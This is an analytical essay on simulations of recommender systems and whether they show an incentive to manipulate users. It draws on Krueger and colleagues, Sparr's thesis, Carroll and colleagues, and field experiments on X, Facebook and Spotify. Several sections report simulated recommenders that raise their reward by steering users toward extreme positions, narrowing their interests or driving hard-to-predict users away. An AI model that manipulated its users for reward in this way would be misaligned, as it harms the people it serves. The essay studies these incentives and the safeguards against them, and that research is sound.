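A recommender can gain from changing its users even if it isn't rewarded for clicks. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies a recommender judged on how accurately it predicts which article a user will click on. It can become more accurate by learning about users, but also by narrowing their interests or losing the users who are hard to predict. For example, if it predicts correctly 80% of the time for half of its visitors and 40% of the time for the other half, its overall accuracy is 60%. If the second half leaves, its accuracy rises to 80% without it learning anything new about users.

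Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner acts as though the incentive were absent. Differences in the best attainable reward help determine whether an incentive to steer is present. Training a recommender to be myopic is supposed to keep that incentive hidden.

They used a small game to test whether it does. An agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current and previous choices.

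| Previous choice | Reward for defecting | Reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always costs 0.5 now and adds 1 to the next reward. A planner should therefore cooperate, and a myopic agent should defect.

Ordinary myopic learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often cooperated, even though each had a discount factor of zero. In a separate test, myopic Q-learning agents mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only from a starting point chosen to make this possible. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. A platform that repeatedly tests several recommenders and keeps the most successful one might similarly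 select for steering.

Their news simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. When the recommender puts an article at the top of the page, the user's interest in that type always grows. The user also becomes more or less likely to return, depending on their interest in the top article.

Krueger and colleagues trained groups of 20 recommenders, with and without selecting the most accurate ones. Selection made accuracy rise faster and users' interests change faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and usually only one type of user was left after a few hundred rounds. Accurate recommenders might change users more even without selection, so the researchers also compared recommenders with the same accuracy. In that comparison, selection led to more change only above 60% accuracy, and to less change at low accuracy.

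The formulas in the paper can't produce such accuracy. They rescale each user's interests to length 1 and turn them into click probabilities with an unscaled softmax. Even the most predictable user would then click on their favourite of the ten types only about 24% of the time. The code presumably scales interests differently. The pattern also required users' loyalty to change faster than their interests.

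Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that it could not benefit from the changes it had caused. This prevented most of the cooperation in the game but did not work in the news simulation. They suggest that once the user populations in the copies had diverged, a learner had to behave differently in each one.

### Changing only the reward

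The most direct way to separate the effects of the reward from those of the update rule is to keep the simulated users the same and change the recommender's reward. The master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) does this. Users and articles have positions between −1 and 1, and the recommender chooses among seven categories from far left to far right. An article moves a user's position toward its own if the two are less than 1 apart, and away from it if they are further apart. The probability of a click depends only on the distance between user and article, so users at any position are about equally likely to click on content that suits them.

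If every click counts, the best possible reward is therefore almost the same everywhere. It is slightly higher for users in the middle of a category, because a random article from that category will usually be closer to them. A planner should gain little from steering. Sparr's planner had no higher a click rate than a hand-written rule that tries different categories and then keeps showing the most successful one. But the planner lost fewer users, which Sparr attributes to it spending less time finding out what they liked. Sparr then trained planners that earned rewards only for clicks on certain categories, and tested each recommender on the same 1,000 users.

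| Recommender | Clicks that earn a reward | Overall click rate | Share of users who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | All | 61% | 20% |
| Planner | All | 60% | 15% |
| Planner | Far left and far right only | 59% | 18% |
| Planner | Lean left, centre and lean right only | 51% | 23% |

The planner rewarded only for extreme content moved most of the users who stayed on the platform to about −0.8 or 0.8. It showed slightly partisan users mild content from their own side first, then extreme content. About half of the users who started in the centre left before it could move them far enough.

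The planner rewarded for moderate content drew users toward the centre, but on average they stopped at around −0.25 and 0.25. These positions lie within the lean-left and lean-right categories, so users there already click on content that earns a full reward. The condition predicts this, because the recommender gains nothing by moving users further once the best attainable reward stops rising.

Sparr regards the lower click rates and the loss of users as strong arguments against deploying such systems. But the polarizing planner's overall click rate was only one percentage point lower than that of the planner rewarded for all clicks, so a platform that earned more from extreme content would lose little by using the polarizing planner.

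Carroll and colleagues also tested a different reward on the same simulated users. To each item's engagement, they added its value under the user's initial preferences and its value under the preferences the user would have developed with random slates. With this reward, engagement under the planner fell from 7.49 to 5.28, but the value of what users consumed, judged by their initial preferences, rose from −0.08 to 6.21. The users' update rule was the same in both versions, so the extreme steering in the first came from the reward.

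The new reward also penalizes changes that users might welcome, and a platform would have to estimate the preferences it depends on. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to estimate these preferences from records of slates and choices. The model overestimated the original planner's value under initial preferences, at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08, but it still ranked the two planners correctly.

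### What a built-in incentive can test

The simulations reward steering for different reasons, and only some require the recommender to give anything up.

| Simulation | Reward | Why some states earn more | Is there an initial loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rossi and colleagues | Clicks | The catalogue has only extreme articles, or partisans are keener | No, if the recommender knows the user's opinion |
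| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Clicks | Opposing articles increase clicks on the user's own side | Yes, 0.3 clicks per opposing article for a strong partisan |
| Carroll and colleagues | Value of the chosen item | Users choose more reliably in one region | Probably, because users start far from that region |
| Krueger and colleagues | Accurate predictions | Narrow interests are easier to predict | Not necessarily |
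| Sparr, extreme clicks only | Clicks on far-left and far-right content | Only users near the extremes often click on it | Yes, for moderate users |

Building the incentive into a simulation is a reasonable way to test algorithms. If researchers know that steering increases the reward, they can check whether a training method learns to steer and whether a safeguard prevents it. Carroll and colleagues designed their setup for this purpose and acknowledge that not all real settings would give a planner the same incentive. Krueger and colleagues likewise say that their simulated users change by construction, and that the finding is the additional change caused by the training method. Neither result shows that steering real users would increase the reward.

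Some of the papers make broader claims. Carroll and colleagues, for example, write in their abstract that systems trained to maximize long-term reward will have direct incentives to manipulate users. This is true only if the system can get more reward from users whose preferences it has changed.

Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that risks of user tampering are inevitable when a recommender measures success by engagement and can learn how its choices affect later success. They base this on a causal diagram in which a recommendation affects the user's interests, which affect later clicks. That link is necessary for steering to increase the reward, but not sufficient. With vectors of fixed length and a complete catalogue, recommendations can change what a user will like later, yet no plan yields more reward than showing each user an exact match for their current interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans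 are more cautious about their simulation, which they say contributes less to understanding how tampering would appear in a real system.

Sparr does not claim that platforms manipulate users in this way, or that they could with current methods. But Sparr expects simulations of political opinion to become nearly perfect as companies collect more data, and nothing in the thesis's experiments supports that prediction.

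A platform could look for the incentive to steer users by comparing how often different users click on the content that suits them best. If partisans click on 8% of such articles and moderates on 5%, the highest reward the platform can get may be greater for users with more extreme views. However, the partisans might just click more on everything. To find out whether a moderate who became partisan would click more, the platform would have to follow individual users as their views changed and compare them with similar users whose views stayed the same.

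## Using models of political opinion for consumer taste

The classic opinion models describe people who argue about one contested issue, such as a tax. Such a model needs few changes to describe a person choosing films. The other person's opinion becomes the item's position, the weight on that person becomes the item's influence, and agreement becomes a rating. Dean and Morgenstern did this with the geometric rule, which Hązła and colleagues had designed for political and advertising campaigns. They kept the formula, but let each entry of the vector stand for something like a film genre and let each user receive different items. The result looks natural because many recommenders already predict ratings with an inner product of user and item vectors.

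Kasirzadeh and Evans state in a footnote that they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, but one of their examples shows why the words are worth distinguishing. Two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the example to show that identical click histories can hide different interests. The clicks also don't show either student's opinions, since Alice may disagree with every article she reads.

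### Disliking jazz

On an opinion scale from −1 to 1, each end is a real position, such as opposing or supporting a proposal. In the click model of Rossi and colleagues, a user at −1 clicks on every article against the proposal. If 1 meant loving jazz, the same formula would require songs that appeal to people because they dislike jazz, but someone who hates jazz may like folk, metal or no music at all.

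This changes how repulsion affects a recommender. If a user with the preference (−0.6, 0.8) sees 11 items at (1, 0) under the geometric rule with $\eta = 0.1$, the preference moves to (−0.91, 0.42).

| What the two entries stand for | Items in the catalogue | Best rating before | Best rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz and folk | Jazz, folk | 0.80, for folk | 0.42, for folk |
| A tax and local sport | For the tax, against the tax, sport | 0.80, for sport | 0.91, for articles against the tax |

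A recommender can benefit later from provoking a political user, because the user moves toward the opposite content and the catalogue contains it. A music listener who is provoked only loses interest. A negative number can still mean a low rating in a model of musical taste, but there is no opposite content for the listener to move toward. A simulation that gives every item in a music catalogue an opposite can therefore create an incentive to steer users that a real music service wouldn't have.

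### Room for several tastes

A person has one opinion on how high a tax should be, so moving toward one answer means moving away from others. Tastes can coexist, and someone can grow fond of jazz without liking folk any less. The linear drift rule can't represent this. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a listener who starts at 0.2 for jazz and 0.9 for folk ends up at 0.72 and 0.31 after ten jazz songs. One alternative changes only the tastes that an item appeals to:

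$$u_k(t+1) = u_k(t) + \gamma\,x_k\,\big(1-u_k(t)\big)$$

Here $u_k$ is the user's liking for genre $k$ and $x_k$ is how much of that genre the item contains. The same ten songs raise the user's liking for jazz to 0.72 and leave their liking for folk at 0.9.

People's time is limited, though, so genres do compete for it. If someone who plays ten hours of folk a week adds five hours of jazz, folk's share of their listening falls from 100% to 67%, even though they still play ten hours of it. Averaging rules and vectors of fixed length are therefore reasonable models of how people divide their time, but poor models of how much they like each thing.

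Models that give each user a single ideal point also handle multiple tastes badly. A tax rate halfway between two others is a compromise that both sides might accept. But a model that places a fan of jazz and metal halfway between the two genres would pick jazz-metal fusion as the best match, and the fan might hate it. Giving each user several ideal points would solve this, and bounded confidence could then apply around each one.

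### Songs don't reply

People in DeGroot's model reach consensus because they revise their opinions in response to one another. A song is fixed, so the listener ends up fully adopting whatever the recommender repeats, as Anna and Ben did. But newspaper articles are fixed too, so this is more a difference between conversations and feeds than between opinions and tastes.

Repetition is a bigger difficulty, because people tire of it. Dean and Morgenstern point out that boredom makes people like a repeated item less, whereas in their model liking an item leads to liking it more. Suppose a listener values jazz at 0.9 and folk at 0.7. Under the linear rule, a greedy recommender would play jazz forever. But if each play takes 0.3 off that genre's value, and the loss then halves every round, the recommender plays jazz first, then folk (0.7 against 0.6), then jazz again (0.75 against 0.4), and keeps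 alternating.

The listener's underlying tastes never change in this example. They work like an anchor, because liking returns to them after a break. But each genre needs its own anchor, and the Friedkin–Johnsen model has only a single innate opinion. A single anchor also can't represent someone who wants different music at the gym and at dinner.

### Being wrong about a film

Models in which people reason their way to a correct answer, like the Bayesian players in the game with two bags, make no sense for tastes themselves. Evidence can show that someone overestimates how much money a tax raised, but it can't show that someone is mistaken to enjoy jazz.

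Models of political opinion do make sense for what people expect of items they haven't tried. Suppose a user expects to rate a film 3 out of 5, watches it because the site recommends it, and rates it 4.5. A drift rule treats this as a change of taste, but the user may just have learned what the film is like. This learning tapers off, since recommending the same film again adds little information. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* cites a field experiment by Aridor and colleagues (2024) as evidence that recommendations affect how good people think items are.

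An opinion on a policy usually combines a factual belief about what the policy does with a preference among the results. If a model represents a user's opinion as a single number, we can't tell from a change in that number whether the belief or the preference changed.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds for three months. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switches in both directions on X in 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had used the chronological feed beforehand, and the experiment moved some of them to the algorithmic one.

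*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a video site that resembled YouTube. The researchers varied how partisan the recommendations were. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment described earlier that re-ranked hostile political posts in people's X feeds.

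| Experiment | Length of treatment | Effect on behaviour | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, algorithm off | Three months | Lower engagement | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues, slanted video recommendations | About 23 minutes | Little effect on political behaviour | No detectable polarization |
| Piccardi and colleagues, hostile posts moved down or up | Seven days | No significant change in likes, reposts or time spent | Warmth toward the other party up 2.1 or down 2.5 points out of 100 |
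| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | Seven weeks | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations, more conservative accounts followed | Policy and news opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, partisanship unchanged |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | Seven weeks | Engagement down 0.06, not significant | None detected |

The experiments by Liu and colleagues were too short to test slow drift, but they are evidence against fast drift. If each video lasted five minutes and all of them took the same side, a simulated user with $\gamma = 0.1$ would close more than a third of the gap to that side in 23 minutes. Experiments with thousands of participants would be unlikely to miss an effect that large.

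The effects of switching on X's algorithm were small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks, Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost. The estimated effect on partisanship and dislike of the other party was almost exactly zero, and precise enough to rule out a change of more than about 0.04 standard deviations. The University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities. If so, a simulation needs at least two political variables, one that changes quickly and one that changes slowly.

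### Why switching off did nothing

Averaging models do not easily explain why switching the algorithm on and switching it off had different effects. In these models, when a user who has settled under one feed moves to the other, their opinions should shift by the same amount and at the same speed in either direction. Switching the algorithm off should therefore have made opinions about 0.12 standard deviations less conservative. The estimated shift was 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a standard error of about 0.02.

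Gauthier and colleagues found that the effect probably persisted because of the accounts people followed. Users who switched to the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. As a result, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of users who had stayed on the chronological setting. Switching off the algorithm leaves these accounts in place, so much of the content stays the same. The users who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. A simulation that stores only a user's opinion can't represent followed accounts, so it would have to treat the persistence as a weak anchor.

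The results by party are also evidence about the update rule. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. Plain averaging predicts that Democrats would move right more than the other group, because conservative posts were further from their views and the share of those posts rose more for them. Repulsion predicts that Democrats would move left. Their views barely changed, and the overall shift came from Republicans and independents. This fits biased assimilation or a confidence bound better than averaging or repulsion, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

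In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, reducing hostile posts also reduced anger by 5 points and sadness by 4 points on 100-point scales while people were using the feed. Neither effect was significant in the survey afterwards. Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in one treatment and rose by 23% in the other, yet both treatments changed warmth toward the other party by similar amounts. Under a linear rule, the reduction would have had four times the effect of the increase. The estimates are too imprecise to reject that, because the confidence intervals are about 0.2 to 4.1 points for the reduction and 0.2 to 4.8 for the increase.

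### Does consumption move more easily?

Holtz and colleagues (2020) ran a field experiment on podcast recommendations on Spotify. One group got recommendations based on the music they had listened to, and the other got podcasts that were popular among people of similar age and background. Personalisation increased podcast streams by about 29%. It made each user's podcasts about 12% less diverse, but diversity across all users rose by 6%.

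An earlier retail experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2018) found the opposite. Recommendations based on other customers' behaviour made individual shoppers' purchases more diverse but purchases as a whole less diverse. The results may conflict because the comparison groups differed. The Spotify experiment compared personalised recommendations with popular ones, which push everybody toward the same podcasts, while the retail experiment compared recommendations with no recommendations.

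A 29% increase in podcast streams cannot be compared directly with a shift of 0.12 standard deviations in opinion, because the two figures measure different things. People can stream more podcasts because the service shows them better ones, even if their tastes stay the same. Similarly, when American households moved to another state, the initial, rapid change in their purchases reflected differences in supply.

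The results of the feed experiments are also inconsistent. Switching off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram changed behaviour but had no detectable effect on attitudes, while the re-ranking experiment on X changed feelings with no detectable effect on engagement. When Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm on, the likelihood of following conservative accounts rose by 0.17 standard deviations, close to the 0.12 effect on opinions, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. What people consume clearly responds quickly to what a platform offers, but there is no good evidence here that their underlying tastes move more easily than their opinions.

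### Simulating purchases without preferences

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates two years of shopping and music listening without any rule for how tastes change. It uses purchase records from 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 Last.fm users to start the simulation and to set how many items each user picks per day.

For each pick, the user chooses from the recommender's list of 20 items with a probability called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses alone. Users who choose alone draw on a set in which 40% of the items are popular with everyone, 40% are items they have often picked before and 20% are new to them. Every simulated month, Barlacchi and colleagues retrain the recommender on the choices so far.

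Users choosing alone pick by softmax from this set. Leaving out a term that is the same for every item and so has no effect on the choice, the value of item $i$ to user $u$ is

$$V_{u,i} = G_u\,\log(1+s_i) + \frac{\lambda}{1+s_i} + \text{noise}$$

where $s_i$ is how often all users have picked the item and $\lambda$ sets a bonus for rare items. $G_u$ is the Gini coefficient of the user's past picks. It is 0 if the user has picked every item in their history equally often, and close to 1 if one item among many accounts for nearly everything.

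Barlacchi and colleagues say this value reflects the user's intrinsic preference, but nothing in it measures whether the item suits the user. Personal taste enters only through the 40% of the set that comes from the user's own history. The Gini coefficient determines how strongly the user favors popular items. Ignoring noise and the rarity bonus, and with a softmax temperature of 1, a user with a Gini of 0.3 is about four times as likely to pick an item with 1,000 past picks as one with 10. At a Gini of 0.6, the ratio is 15. Users therefore favor popular items more strongly as their consumption becomes more concentrated.

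At the end of the two years, individual consumption was usually more even when adoption rates were higher, especially on Last.fm. On Amazon, total demand was also more concentrated at higher adoption rates, a combination researchers call the diversity paradox. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient for total purchases was 0.71 if nobody used the recommendations and 0.95 if everybody always did. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, the group's 2025 study of Amazon purchases, had found the same pattern and concluded that the feedback loop increases individual diversity.

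The 2026 study also followed users over time but found that individual consumption became steadily less even at every adoption rate. Heavy use of recommendations gave users a more even starting point but did not stop the decline. The apparent diversification was also sometimes superficial. On Last.fm, the most popular music gained plays mainly from people who already listened to it.

It is unclear how much of the decline the recommender causes. The adoption rates include zero, at which users ignore the recommendations completely. The measure may also create part of the trend if, as its definition suggests, it covers each user's whole history. For example, a shopper might always pick coffee with probability 70% and each of three other products with probability 10%. Their Gini coefficient would be 0 after the first purchase and approach 0.45 in the long run, although their habits never change.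 The coefficient also ignores products the user has never bought, so someone who buys only coffee scores 0, the same as someone who divides their purchases evenly among 50 products.

These simulations can produce lasting effects without opinion dynamics. Once a user picks a recommended item, it becomes part of their history and can reappear among their options when they choose without a recommendation. Followed accounts on X have a similar effect. However, the simulated history favours only that item, while drift in a preference vector makes every similar item more attractive.

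Because the simulations leave out tastes, they can show that a recommender changed what people bought, but not whether people came to like it. The 2025 study also lists price sensitivity, brand loyalty and novelty-seeking as missing from its choice model, and says that the results need checking against long-term data on real customers. Of these missing factors, novelty-seeking could matter most for the decline in diversity, because the simulated users never tire of the items they have picked most often. If they did, their consumption might stop narrowing.
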